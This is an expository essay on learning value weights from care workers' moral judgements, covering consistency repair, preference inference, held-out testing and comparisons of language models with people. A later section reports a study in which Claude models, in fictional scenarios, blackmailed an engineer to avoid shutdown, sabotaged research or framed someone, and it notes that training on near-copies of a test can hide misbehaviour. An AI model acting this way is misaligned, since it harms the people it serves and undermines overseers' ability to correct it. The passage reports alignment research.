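To decide N1, the service could ask the care worker about trading one unit of autonomy for one unit of safety, which has the vector (1, -1, 0). If the care worker chooses safety, that settles N1 in favour of the microphone, because N1 equals this vector plus J3. If the care worker chooses autonomy, N1 stays open, because weights of (0.35, 0.37, 0.28) still favour the microphone and the autonomy-leaning weights still count against it.

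Asking about N1 would certainly settle N1, but another question may settle more of the open dilemmas. The table shows how many of the 14 each question would settle, including the one asked about.

| Question | If the care worker chooses safety | If the care worker does not |
|---|---|---|
| (1, -1, 0) | 8, including N1 | 8, but not N1 |
| N1 | 3 | 9 |

Asking about the plain trade settles eight dilemmas whatever the answer. Asking about N1 settles slightly more if the care worker rejects the microphone and far fewer otherwise. The plain trade is therefore the better question unless the service expects a rejection or needs an answer about this client tonight. It is probably also easier to answer, since only two values conflict.

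### How a repair can decide a new case

All this assumes that the judgements are consistent. If the care worker's answer about the motion sensors (J5) is included, the service has to drop J1, J3 or J5, and its choice affects both new cases.

| Judgement dropped | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|
| J5 (sensors) | Open | Use the microphone |
| J1 (nurse) | Do not use it | Do not use it |
| J3 (symptom) | Do not use it | Do not use it |

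J5 has the vector (-3, 1, 1), which is N2 reversed, so keeping it settles N2 against the microphone. Adding one unit of safety gives (-2, 1, 1), which is N1 reversed, so keeping J5 also settles N1 against the microphone. An analyst who drops J5 as an outlier, perhaps because it is the most recent answer, is in effect deciding to put a microphone in the bedroom of the client on blood thinners.

Greco and colleagues describe a procedure that finds every smallest set of comparisons whose removal restores consistency. The computer finds one such set, adds a condition that rules it out, and searches again. Greco and colleagues suggest showing all these sets to the decision maker. One could go further and treat a case as settled only if the answer is the same whichever set is removed. N1 and N2 would then remain unsettled, but the case of the client who wants to leave the tracker at home would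 be settled, since the answer is yes whichever judgement the service drops.

### Mistakes that look like values

More questions can close the gaps described so far, but they cannot show whether a judgement reflects what the care worker values or a mistake about how to achieve it.

Suppose the care worker has the safety-leaning weights but believes that measures at night prevent only half as many falls as they really do. They would score N1 as (1, -1, -1), which gives a weighted sum of -0.20, so they reject the microphone. The correct score gives +0.20, so their own values favour it. Someone with the autonomy-leaning weights who understands the risks perfectly would also reject the microphone. An assistant that only has to predict the answer can ignore why each person rejects it, but an assistant with better information about falls should correct the first person's decision and respect the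 second's.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's errors and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. These three explanations, for example, all reproduce J1 to J4:

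| What the care worker values | How the care worker decides |
|---|---|
| Safety, autonomy and privacy, weighted 3, 2 and 2 | Picks the option with the higher total |
| The opposite, weighted -3, -2 and -2 | Picks the option with the lower total |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed list of answers |

Observing the care worker in every possible situation would not show which of the reward functions compatible with the behaviour is the right one. Acting cautiously would not protect a system that considered all of them possible. Whatever the system did, its loss under at least one of them would be at least half the worst possible loss.

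Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, does not pick out the first explanation, even though it seems the most natural. The second explanation takes hardly any more code than the first, since it only reverses two signs. The third is among the shortest possible, because any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour. A realistic explanation has to contain more, including how strong each bias is and when it operates. They mention an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they call its conclusion a conjecture.

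Nobody seriously believes that care workers are trying to harm their clients and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this confidence comes from assumptions about people, which they call normative assumptions, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them. The compatible weights also depend on such an assumption, because they include only weights under which the care worker picks the option with the higher total.

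A service can make its assumptions explicit. It might ask care workers how many falls they expect a microphone to prevent, compare their answers with its records, and correct the scores where they differ. The service would then be treating wrong estimates as errors and everything else as values, which seems reasonable for falls. It is harder to say whether a care worker who gives in to a persuasive client is making an error or showing respect.

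### The same verdicts for different reasons

Two people can also agree for different reasons. Suppose two care workers both refuse to send camera footage to the family, one because it reduces privacy and the other because the client has not agreed. If no client so far has agreed, their judgements are identical. They will disagree about the first client who does agree, so a dilemma involving such a client can reveal the difference in their reasons.

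Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, consider moral theories that agree about which options are right in every possible situation. They describe a theory by which properties of the options matter in each situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. A weighted sum is the special case in which each property has a fixed weight and the weights are added together. A theory determines which options are right, but several different theories can usually produce the same list of right options.

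Their simplest example is ethical egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own interests. On one version, different things matter for different people, so Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Ben's matters when Ben is. On another, the same thing matters for everyone, and that thing is the chooser's own welfare. No choice by Ann or Ben could show which version is correct.

Some differences between theories do affect their verdicts. Suppose a dinner party has a big, a medium and a small piece of cake. It is polite to take the medium or small piece, but once the big one has gone, taking the medium one is greedy. No ranking of the three pieces reproduces both verdicts, so a theory has to take account of politeness, which depends on which other pieces are available. A similar case in home care would be an option that is acceptable only when a more intrusive one is available.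 A model that scores each option separately cannot represent this, however many judgements it is given.

Dietrich and List compare the problem to science, where two theories may predict all the same observations. Unlike some philosophers, they think the choice between moral theories matters even when the theories always give the same verdicts, because a theory should also explain why an act is right. If two theories agree on every case, choosing between them cannot affect any new decision. But the people running a service can only check agreement on the cases they have collected. They should want to know each theory's reasons, because those reasons may lead to different answers in a new case, such as one involving a device that did not exist when the care workers gave their judgements.

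### Weights that change with the situation

The same approach helps if the weights themselves depend on the situation. Suppose autonomy counts for more when a client already lives with a camera in every room. The service could raise the weight on autonomy in such homes, or it could keep the weights fixed and add a separate dimension for autonomy in those homes. Both models give the same answers, and Dietrich and List show that nearly all theories with changing weights have a counterpart with fixed weights. So the service has to decide which features of a situation to record.

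If it records none of them, the test for settled cases can go wrong. Suppose the care worker weighs things differently at night, and made judgement J1 at night but J3 during the day. Adding the two judgements then mixes two sets of weights, so the sum doesn't settle N2. The night weights might be (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), in which case the worker would still make judgement J1 but would reject the microphone even for the client on blood thinners. A related failure occurs when people care about the pattern of all decisions, such as sharing visits fairly, because single cases may not show that priority.

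In this situation, a logistic model fitted to pooled answers ranks the options by a Borda count, which credits an option for how often it beats the others but not for how much. *AllotNet* (2026) explains this, citing earlier work. Suppose sharing a client's location is better by 1 unit in the 60% of cases where the client is alert, and worse by 10 units in the 40% where the client is confused. If the care worker always picks the better option but nobody records the client's state, sharing is chosen 60% of the time and the model recommends it. On average, though, sharing is worse by 3.4 units. *AllotNet* avoids this by learning several sets of weights and using recorded facts about the situation to decide which apply.

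Splitting the judgements leaves fewer of them to constrain each set of weights, so more cases are left open. If every situation had its own weights, no judgement would settle any case but its own. A service therefore needs a reason for separating day from night other than to remove a contradiction.

Language models' trade-offs vary widely with context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the rate at which models traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47 between deployment contexts, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. J1 and J2 allow the weight on autonomy to be anywhere from half to twice the weight on safety, so a model that weighed the two equally in one context would break one of those judgements after a shift of the median size. The shifts can also have a consistent direction. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*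 (2026), adding contextual details to moral scenarios made nearly all the models more likely to break a rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

Some shifts may be justified. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or a stock of insulin in the left-hand room that many diabetics may need if the blockade continues. Utilitarianism favours saving the insulin if the robot's forecast is correct, but the robot has little time or computing power, so the forecast is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil propose giving utilitarianism less weight when assessing the left-hand room and its usual weight when assessing the right-hand room.

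This has the strange consequence that an option can win even when every theory ranks it lower. Suppose utilitarianism scores the rooms at 10 (left) and 9 (right), and a theory based on duties scores them at 2 and 1. Both theories prefer the left-hand room, and with equal weights it wins 6 to 5. But if the weight on utilitarianism falls to 0.1 for the left-hand room only, that room's total drops to 2.8 and the right-hand room wins. Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

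It seems better to put the doubt into the scores. If the blockade may end soon, the expected benefit of the insulin is lower, perhaps 6 instead of 10. The right-hand room is then better under utilitarianism itself, and the paradox disappears. Similarly, for the home-care service, doubt about whether a microphone prevents falls is a reason to lower the microphone's safety score without changing the weight on safety.

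### Whether there are weights to find

So far, an open case has meant one where the right weights are still unknown. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure, so some conflicts cannot be resolved without sacrificing something important. On this view, there may be no right weights to discover.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses Berlin's claim to argue against attempts to give AI systems a fixed description of human values. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes as better, worse or equal. If Berlin is right, the true ranking has gaps, so any such function either fills them arbitrarily or leaves out part of what people value. Better data would not help, because the outcomes in those gaps have no true ranking to measure.

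Weights are not always arbitrary, however. The philosopher Ruth Chang has pointed out that an outstanding example of one kind of value is clearly better than a poor example of another, which would be impossible if the two could not be compared at all. J1, which weighs a bad fall against a mild objection, is a comparison of this sort. Chang herself holds that some options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

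A natural reply to Spizzirri is to keep all the compatible weights and rank one option above another only when every set of weights does. This leaves some pairs of options unranked. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) gives a way to find the smallest number of value functions that reproduces both the ranked and the unranked pairs. For N1 and N2 together, the safety-leaning and autonomy-leaning weights are enough.

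The set of compatible weights also passes the small-improvement test, which distinguishes such a gap from a tie. If the microphone in N1 gained another half unit of safety, the case would still be open, because compatible weights such as (0.27, 0.50, 0.23) would still give a verdict against it. With a single choice of weights, the case could be open only if it were a tie, and the extra safety would break the tie.

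The reply is limited because the set looks the same whether it represents ignorance of the care worker's values or a real gap in them, and the two call for different treatment. If the care worker has a view about N1 that nobody has asked for, the service should ask. If N1 has no right answer, forcing one shrinks the set and makes the care worker's values look more precise than they are. If the care worker still cannot decide N1 after thinking it over, the service should record what Flanigan and Si call conflict and keep weights on both sides of the case.

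Some gaps also cannot be represented this way. Suppose the care worker stands by J1 and J3 but cannot decide N2, because losing autonomy and privacy together seems different in kind from losing either alone. Every set of weights that reproduces J1 and J3 favours the microphone in N2, so no collection of them can leave that case open. N2 is therefore worth asking about even though the model already settles it. If the care worker hesitates, the problem is with adding up values at all, and using many sets of weights instead of one does not fix it.

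Spizzirri answers that this reply only postpones the problem. The assistant must either switch the microphone on in N1 or leave it off. It can choose using some particular weights, which brings back the common measure, or choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, which Spizzirri thinks does not scale. This is correct for open cases, but settled cases do not require the assistant to pick particular weights. The problem is therefore more serious the more cases stay open. In the home-care example, 14 of 32 cases stayed open, and one answer about a plain trade would reduce that to six. Asking the client or a care worker about the rest is practical for a bedroom microphone, because nobody has to switch it on within seconds. Where there is no time to ask, someone has to choose a default beforehand, and J1 to J4 provide no grounds for choosing one.

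## Testing the model on dilemmas it has not seen

To find out how often a fitted model is right about new cases, including the open ones, an analyst needs held-out dilemmas, which people have judged but which were not used to fit the model. The meaning of a good score depends on how much the held-out dilemmas differ from those used to fit the model.

### What to hold back

Suppose the home-care service has collected judgements on 400 dilemmas. It can hold some of them back for testing in three ways, each more demanding than the last.

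| Held back | Example | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random dilemmas | One dilemma in five | The model can handle new cases of a familiar kind |
| A pair of values | All dilemmas that set autonomy against privacy | Trade-offs learned from other pairs combine correctly |
| A domain | All dilemmas about care at night | The weights and scores carry over to new circumstances |

Even for the random test, the service should hold back whole dilemmas instead of single answers. If the model is fitted to one care worker's answer to a dilemma and tested on a colleague's answer to the same dilemma, the test case isn't new. *Morality is Contextual* (2025), which groups moral scenarios by how people judge them, tests its predictions in 25 rounds and holds back two scenarios each time. If the service wants to use the model for people who haven't answered any dilemmas, it must also hold back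 all the answers from some people.

Many impressive figures come from randomly chosen test cases. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities predicted 94.4% of language models' held-out choices, but every outcome in those choices must also have appeared in the choices used for fitting, or it would have had no utility. GenEth's 88% agreement with ethicists is even weaker evidence, because most of the test dilemmas had been used for learning.

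Holding back all the dilemmas between a particular pair of values tests the weighted sum. None of the judgements J1 to J4 sets autonomy directly against privacy, so the additive model works out that trade-off from how each value trades against safety. With the best-fitting weights of 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28 and k = 5, it gives a 59% chance that the care worker will let a client share their location with a friend. If predictions for such dilemmas are much worse than for the others, the trade-offs do not combine as a weighted sum requires. GenEth's driving principle, which contradicted itself over the cyclist, would have failed this test.

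If accuracy drops on the held-back night-time dilemmas, the service can refit the weights on half of them and test the new weights on the other half. If that restores the accuracy, the same values matter at night but have different weights. Otherwise, the scores are probably wrong, or something matters at night that nobody has scored.

It also helps to report settled and open cases separately. A wrong prediction on a settled case means that someone's answer was a slip, a score was wrong or the additive model does not suit this person. A wrong prediction on an open case may only mean that the fit picked the wrong weights, which more judgements could correct.

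### Simple baselines

An accuracy of 80% means little without a baseline. If care workers chose the safer option in 75% of the test dilemmas, a model that scores 80% is only five percentage points more accurate than the rule "always choose the safer option". Other useful baselines are weighting all values equally, using only the most important value, and a small decision tree.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) show why language models should be compared with simpler ones. They used 40 choices from each of 132 people about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers trained four language models on everyone's first 30 choices and tested them on the last ten. Training raised the accuracy of the best one, Qwen-3-14B, from 58.0% to 76.7%, but a decision tree fitted to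 the same choices scored 77.6%. The tree used only a few branching rules about the three features, so the language model's general knowledge of medicine and morality gave it no advantage over the tree in predicting these choices.

### The ceiling set by people themselves

People sometimes change their answer to the same dilemma, so a model can do no better than always predict the answer they give more often. In Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, that prediction would be right about 99% of the time on easy pairs of patients and about 86% on hard ones, so the maximum accuracy on an even mix is 92.5%.

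Suppose two models both score 90% on that mix. The last column shows how they would do if nine out of ten cases were easy, as they may be in a service's daily work.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Even mix | Nine easy to one hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 99% | 86% | 92.5% | 97.7% |
| Model A | 99% | 81% | 90% | 97.2% |
| Model B | 94% | 86% | 90% | 93.2% |

Model A predicts easy cases as well as possible but falls five points short of the best possible result on close calls. Model B predicts close calls as well as possible but gets too many easy cases wrong, which suggests a faulty score or a missing value. Model A looks almost perfect on the daily caseload, but its errors are concentrated in the dilemmas where the service most needs help.

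The service should decide which cases are hard by how often people change their answers or disagree. If it relied on the model's own closeness scores, it would count a hard case as easy whenever the model was confidently wrong about it. The service also needs plenty of hard cases, because with only 20, an accuracy of 81% is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to five points takes about 240 cases.

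The ceiling is an estimate, and it comes out too high when the question is repeated only a few times. If a researcher asks the same question ten times and someone answers each time by tossing a coin, their more frequent answer will make up 62% of the ten on average, although nobody could predict their next answer more than half the time.

A single model for a whole group also has a lower maximum accuracy, because people disagree with each other. In another set of 14 kidney dilemmas that Dickerson and colleagues used, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. A model that gives one answer per dilemma can therefore match at most 82.7% of those answers, so a score below 90% doesn't show that the model has missed anything.

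### Whether confidence matches accuracy

The logistic model also assigns a probability to each answer, and these probabilities can also be tested on held-out dilemmas. If the model is calibrated, about 90% of the answers to which it gave a probability of about 90% should be right.

Suppose the home-care model, with k = 5, predicts an option with 90% probability in dilemmas whose weighted sum is 0.44, but care workers choose that option only 80% of the time. The model is overconfident, and lowering k to just over 3 would correct these predictions. If the model is overconfident at every level of predicted probability, lowering k may be enough. If it is overconfident only in dilemmas about privacy, the weight on privacy or the privacy scores are more likely to be wrong.

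A model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about every individual. For example, if care workers are evenly split between two answers, a pooled model that gives each answer a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated. The service should therefore also check calibration for individuals or groups.

Language models often fail to recognise that a choice is evenly balanced. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas and described characters with different views about each. A model had to work out whether a character would find an action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". GPT-5 was right 95.4% of the time when the character saw both sides but favoured one, but only 24.1% of the time when the character endorsed both sides equally. This weakness is not visible in its overall accuracy of 86.1%, which is not far below the 92.8% that two people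 achieved on a sample of 50 dilemmas.

### Finding out what the model has missed

A gap below the ceiling means that the model is missing something. In a very large dataset, most of the model's largest errors are flukes, so inspecting them is an unreliable way to find out what is missing. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) develops a method to avoid this problem and applies it to 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, all about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

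Their starting model was a weighted sum with 22 weights. Twenty were for the kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and the other two were penalties for making the car swerve and for crossing illegally. They improved it as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the same decisions, leaving it free to combine the features in any way.
2. Find the dilemmas where the predictions of the network and the simple model differ most.
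3. Work out what those dilemmas have in common, and add that to the simple model as a new feature.
4. Refit the simple model and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.

Comparing the simple model with the network instead of the data reduces the effect of noise. Let f be the true answer to a dilemma, g the simple model's prediction and y the recorded answer, which is f plus random noise with variance σ². The average squared difference between y and g is the average of (f - g)² plus σ². Only the first term shows what the simple model is missing, and as the number of dilemmas grows, the largest differences are more likely to come from noise. A network trained on enough data averages out much of this noise. Agrawal and colleagues judged that they had enough data when the network began to predict better than the simple model.

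The simple model's largest error against the data was on a dilemma whose record was almost certainly faulty. Of the 649 people who saw it, 99.4% had apparently chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, whereas the model had predicted 12%. But in 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of people made that choice, and the network predicted 17%. A researcher who changed the simple model to fit the faulty record would have made the model worse.

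The simple model disagreed most with the network on a dilemma that the simple model got wrong. A car was heading for a human who was crossing illegally, and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The simple model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference between a human and an animal, so it predicted that 70% of people would kill the human. Only 30% did, and the network predicted 27%. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a feature for choices between humans and animals, along with five similar contrasts such as young against old. They added further contrasts and combinations of features in later rounds.

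| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two penalties only | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting model) | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up how people answered each dilemma | 80.4% |

The improvement from 75.6% to 76.8% closed the gap to the network. The average gain is small because most dilemmas did not involve the missing features, but where they did, as with the human and the animal, a prediction could go from badly wrong to right. The 80.4% ceiling is a generous estimate because, unlike the other figures, it comes from the same answers it is meant to predict, so a dilemma that only one person answered counts as perfectly predictable.

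The researchers then ran new experiments on three of the patterns they had found. One confirmed that people were 11% to 28% less willing to save a criminal than other humans when the alternative was a dog. Another tested a choice between a child and an old person. In a weighted sum, adding the same adult to both sides changes nothing, because the adult's weight cancels out. People mostly behaved that way, except when the child's side was crossing illegally. They then penalised that side more if an adult was with the child, presumably because an adult should know better. This difference appeared in three of the four comparisons where the researchers expected it.

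A home-care service will not have millions of judgements, and with little data the network predicted worse than the simple models. The network would also find only overlooked ways of combining the features it receives. If nobody has recorded that clients find the motion sensors humiliating, even the most flexible network trained on safety, autonomy and privacy scores cannot learn this. A small service would do better to pick out wrong predictions on settled cases, check that care workers repeat those answers, and ask them why.

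### Comparing language models with people

A service that uses a language model as a judge can test it on dilemmas that people have already judged. Besides training models, Dickerson and colleagues tested nine without training them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on dilemmas from three earlier studies about which patient should get a kidney. When one patient was better on every count, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and the models nearly always did too. When the choice involved trade-offs, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to how long a patient had waited.

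Agreement on the easy pairs shows only that the models have learned which direction is better for each feature, because any positive weights give the same answer on those pairs, as in the handrail example.

Ranking eight patient profiles shows the trade-offs more clearly. The models agreed with 289 people about the best two profiles and the worst two. Among the middle four, people generally gave youth more weight than light drinking, while many models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of drinking and health, whereas people sometimes preferred an older patient to a young heavy drinker who had had cancer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have different priorities, but there is still reason to test trade-offs separately.

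The models also hardly ever used an option to flip a coin. After training on people's choices, they used it more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on dilemmas where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the dilemmas where the person had flipped a coin. The test therefore has to check whether the model flips a coin on the same dilemmas as the person, not just how often it does so.

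Russo and colleagues found a similar pattern in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. For each dilemma, they asked a model for as many verdicts as people had given and compared the share of each that found the behaviour acceptable. The average gap was about 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 22 for a panel that combined several models. The gap was small where at least 90% of people agreed, but rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel where people were almost evenly split.

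Some of that increase is inevitable with this measure. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 5 points where 95% of people agreed and 45 points where 55% did, even though it never took the minority's side. Russo and colleagues' result therefore shows that the models failed to reproduce the disagreement, but not how often they picked the less popular verdict. A service should measure both, because it needs to identify contested cases as well as the majority's view.

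The models also concentrated on fewer values than people did when explaining their verdicts. The ten values the models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. A list of value dimensions based only on a language model's explanations could easily miss considerations that matter to people.

### Predicting values nobody has revealed

All these tests need people's judgements, but people care about many things they have never judged. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, a preference most people have never had occasion to show. An AI system has to predict such values from the limited sample that people do reveal, which the paper calls the value generalization problem. The problem is most serious for new technologies and disasters, where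 there are no precedents to extrapolate from.

The proposed solution is to learn why people value things. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine. A system that records only her choice might infer that she likes being vaccinated. If it also records her belief that the vaccine prevents flu, it can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict her attitude to other ways of preventing it.

The paper expresses this as V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on other outcomes. V(o) is the total value of an outcome o, and r(o) is its value for its own sake. Each impact is how much o changes the expected value of something else the person cares about. For example, suppose that avoiding the flu is worth 100 units to Miriam, and that she thinks the vaccine reduces her risk from 20% to 5%. If being vaccinated has no value for its own sake, it is worth 15 units to her. A nasal spray that reduced the risk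 to 10% would be worth 10 units, even if she had never heard of it. If she were already immune, neither would be worth anything.

The same reasoning could help a home-care service predict whether a client will accept a device that no client has tried. A client who refuses a bedroom camera because a stranger might see them undress may well accept a radar sensor that detects falls without producing a picture. If they refused the camera because being monitored makes them feel frail, they will probably refuse the radar too. The refusal alone is consistent with both predictions, so knowing the reason for it would help the service choose between them.

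But it can be hard to learn the reason from behaviour. Miriam might have had the vaccination because her employer required it or because she wanted to protect her grandmother. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. De Font-Reaulx uses prior information about a person's beliefs to narrow the possibilities. A service can also ask the person for their reason.

Knowing the reason also does not show how to trade one basic value against another. Judgements about scorpions and catastrophes are easy to predict because both threaten many things people want and offer almost nothing in return. The case of the bedroom microphone in N1 is still open even if everyone understands exactly what the microphone would do. Reasons can help predict how a new option scores on each value, which is a large part of the difficulty with new devices, but the weights still have to come from judgements about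 conflicts between values.

The paper makes its case by argument, but a service could test it. The service could hold back every dilemma about one kind of device, ask care workers why they decided the others as they did, and compare the model's predictions on the held-back dilemmas with and without those reasons. It would first have to decide what counts as a correct prediction when a reason rests on a mistake. De Font-Reaulx asks, for example, whether an AI system should help someone smoke if they want to only because they wrongly think smoking is harmless. The same model could score very differently depending on whether it is tested against people's actual choices or against what they would choose with better information.

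### From judging dilemmas to acting in them

A model that passes all these tests may still behave differently when it can act rather than only answer questions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six language models on cases in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people do report it and whether the model itself would. The models nearly always called reporting right, but predicted that people would often stay silent, especially about relatives. Their answers about themselves were closer to their judgments of what is right than to their predictions about people. That is encouraging, but the study recorded only what the models said they would do, and they had nobody to report a crime to.

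*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour in more realistic conditions. Anthropic had earlier found that its Claude 4 models, when given emails and tools in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The new study measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in three kinds of scenario, which gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples.

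| Further training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of example, with responses that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising users on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The AI made the right choice in all the examples in the second and third rows, so the large difference between those rows must come from how it responded. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. A further result supports this view, though the responses may have differed in other ways too. To produce the advice examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

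The result from the advice examples is also more interesting because these examples resemble the test so little. In them, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on them still changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself and could act on it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs had a similar effect. It reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

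The researchers also ran automated audits across a much wider range of situations, which is equivalent to holding back whole domains. Training on near-copies of the test scenarios improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits. Training on the advice examples produced the best overall audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on near-copies of a test can therefore do harm if it hides a problem that remains elsewhere.

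The lowest figures in the table are probably a little too favourable, because the researchers tried many versions of the training data and could see how each affected the scores. The audits are therefore better evidence, though Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the audits also cover a limited set of situations.

This kind of transfer is still unreliable. Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Results for specific faults are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents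 had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents had a clear target because existing benchmarks could already measure these faults, and nobody has a comparable benchmark for good judgement in general.

Before a home-care service lets an assistant act in real homes, it should test the assistant in a simulated home where it can place a call, switch on a microphone or send footage. The service can then compare the assistant's actions with its verdicts on the same dilemmas. It can also include cases in which the assistant's instructions make the wrong option convenient, such as a target for reducing calls to nurses.

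## Using the model to justify a new decision

Suppose the assistant switches on the bedroom microphone in N2, and the client on blood thinners wakes up and asks why it is listening. The logistic model gives a 92% probability that the care worker would choose to switch it on. Even if that figure is accurate, it is only a prediction of what somebody else would decide. The service could give the client a better answer by showing that the decision follows from judgements people already accept, that it belongs to a coherent set of views, that it came from a fair process, or that it rests on the right reasons.

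### What someone has already accepted

The argument for the microphone in N2 has three premises. It is right to call a nurse after a bad fall despite a mild objection (J1). It is right to tell the doctor about a symptom the client would rather keep private (J3). Gains and losses add up in the same way from one case to the next. Anyone who accepts all three has to accept the microphone, because N2 is J1 plus J3.

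The argument also works in reverse. A care worker who finds a bedroom microphone unacceptable can conclude that one of the premises is false. As with J5, the arithmetic does not show which one.

The strength of the argument depends on how sure the care worker is of the premises. In a valid argument, doubt about the conclusion should not exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises. A care worker who is 90% sure of J1, 90% sure of J3 and 95% sure that gains and losses add up should therefore be at least 75% sure of the verdict about the microphone. If a verdict needed five judgements, each 90% certain, this minimum would fall to 50%, even with no doubt that gains and losses add up. Two settled cases can therefore have very different support, so a service should know how many judgements each one needs.

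The argument also relies on J1 and J3, which the care worker accepted but the client may not. For the client, it shows only that the service is treating them as it treats others. That has some value because it rules out decisions made on a whim, but care workers who habitually overrule people with dementia can do so consistently. The service could instead ask the client about J1 and J3. A client who agrees with both must, like the care worker, either accept the microphone or give up a premise.

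### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium allows that some of the judgements may be bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, the method starts from "considered" judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. People then look for principles that fit these judgements. Where the two conflict, they revise whichever they find less convincing, until judgements and principles agree.

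The initial screening would exclude a care worker's decision to overrule a client if the worker made it to save time at the end of a shift. Discarding hesitant judgements, as Rawls also suggested, would be a mistake when learning weights, because people hesitate most over close calls, which provide the most information about the weights. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected more generally that a lack of confidence in a judgement is no reason to dismiss it before reflection begins.

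Descriptions of the method are usually vague about when to revise a judgement and when to revise a principle. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure that a computer can run. A person accepts some sentences about a topic, called commitments, and adopts a theory, which is a set of principles. Three measures score the combination:

- **Account:** how closely the theory's implications match the commitments.
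- **Systematicity:** how much the theory implies with how few principles.
- **Faithfulness:** how many of the original commitments the person still holds.

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 in the main examples. The procedure finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats until neither changes.

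The test topic has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Someone who starts with 2, 3, 4 and 5 holds contradictory commitments, since 2 rules out 4. The procedure drops 2 and adopts 1 as the only principle, because 1 implies the other three commitments. But someone who starts with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 could end up in either of two equally good equilibria. One has sentence 1 as its principle and gives up 6 and 7, while the other has sentence 2 and gives up 3 and 4. Random choices in the procedure determine which one it reaches.

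The care worker's five judgements resemble the second example. If we treat a set of weights as a single principle, dropping J1, J3 or J5 scores about the same on coherence, since each option gives up one judgement. But only dropping J5 favours the microphone in N2, so coherence alone can't justify the microphone to a care worker who has made all five judgements.

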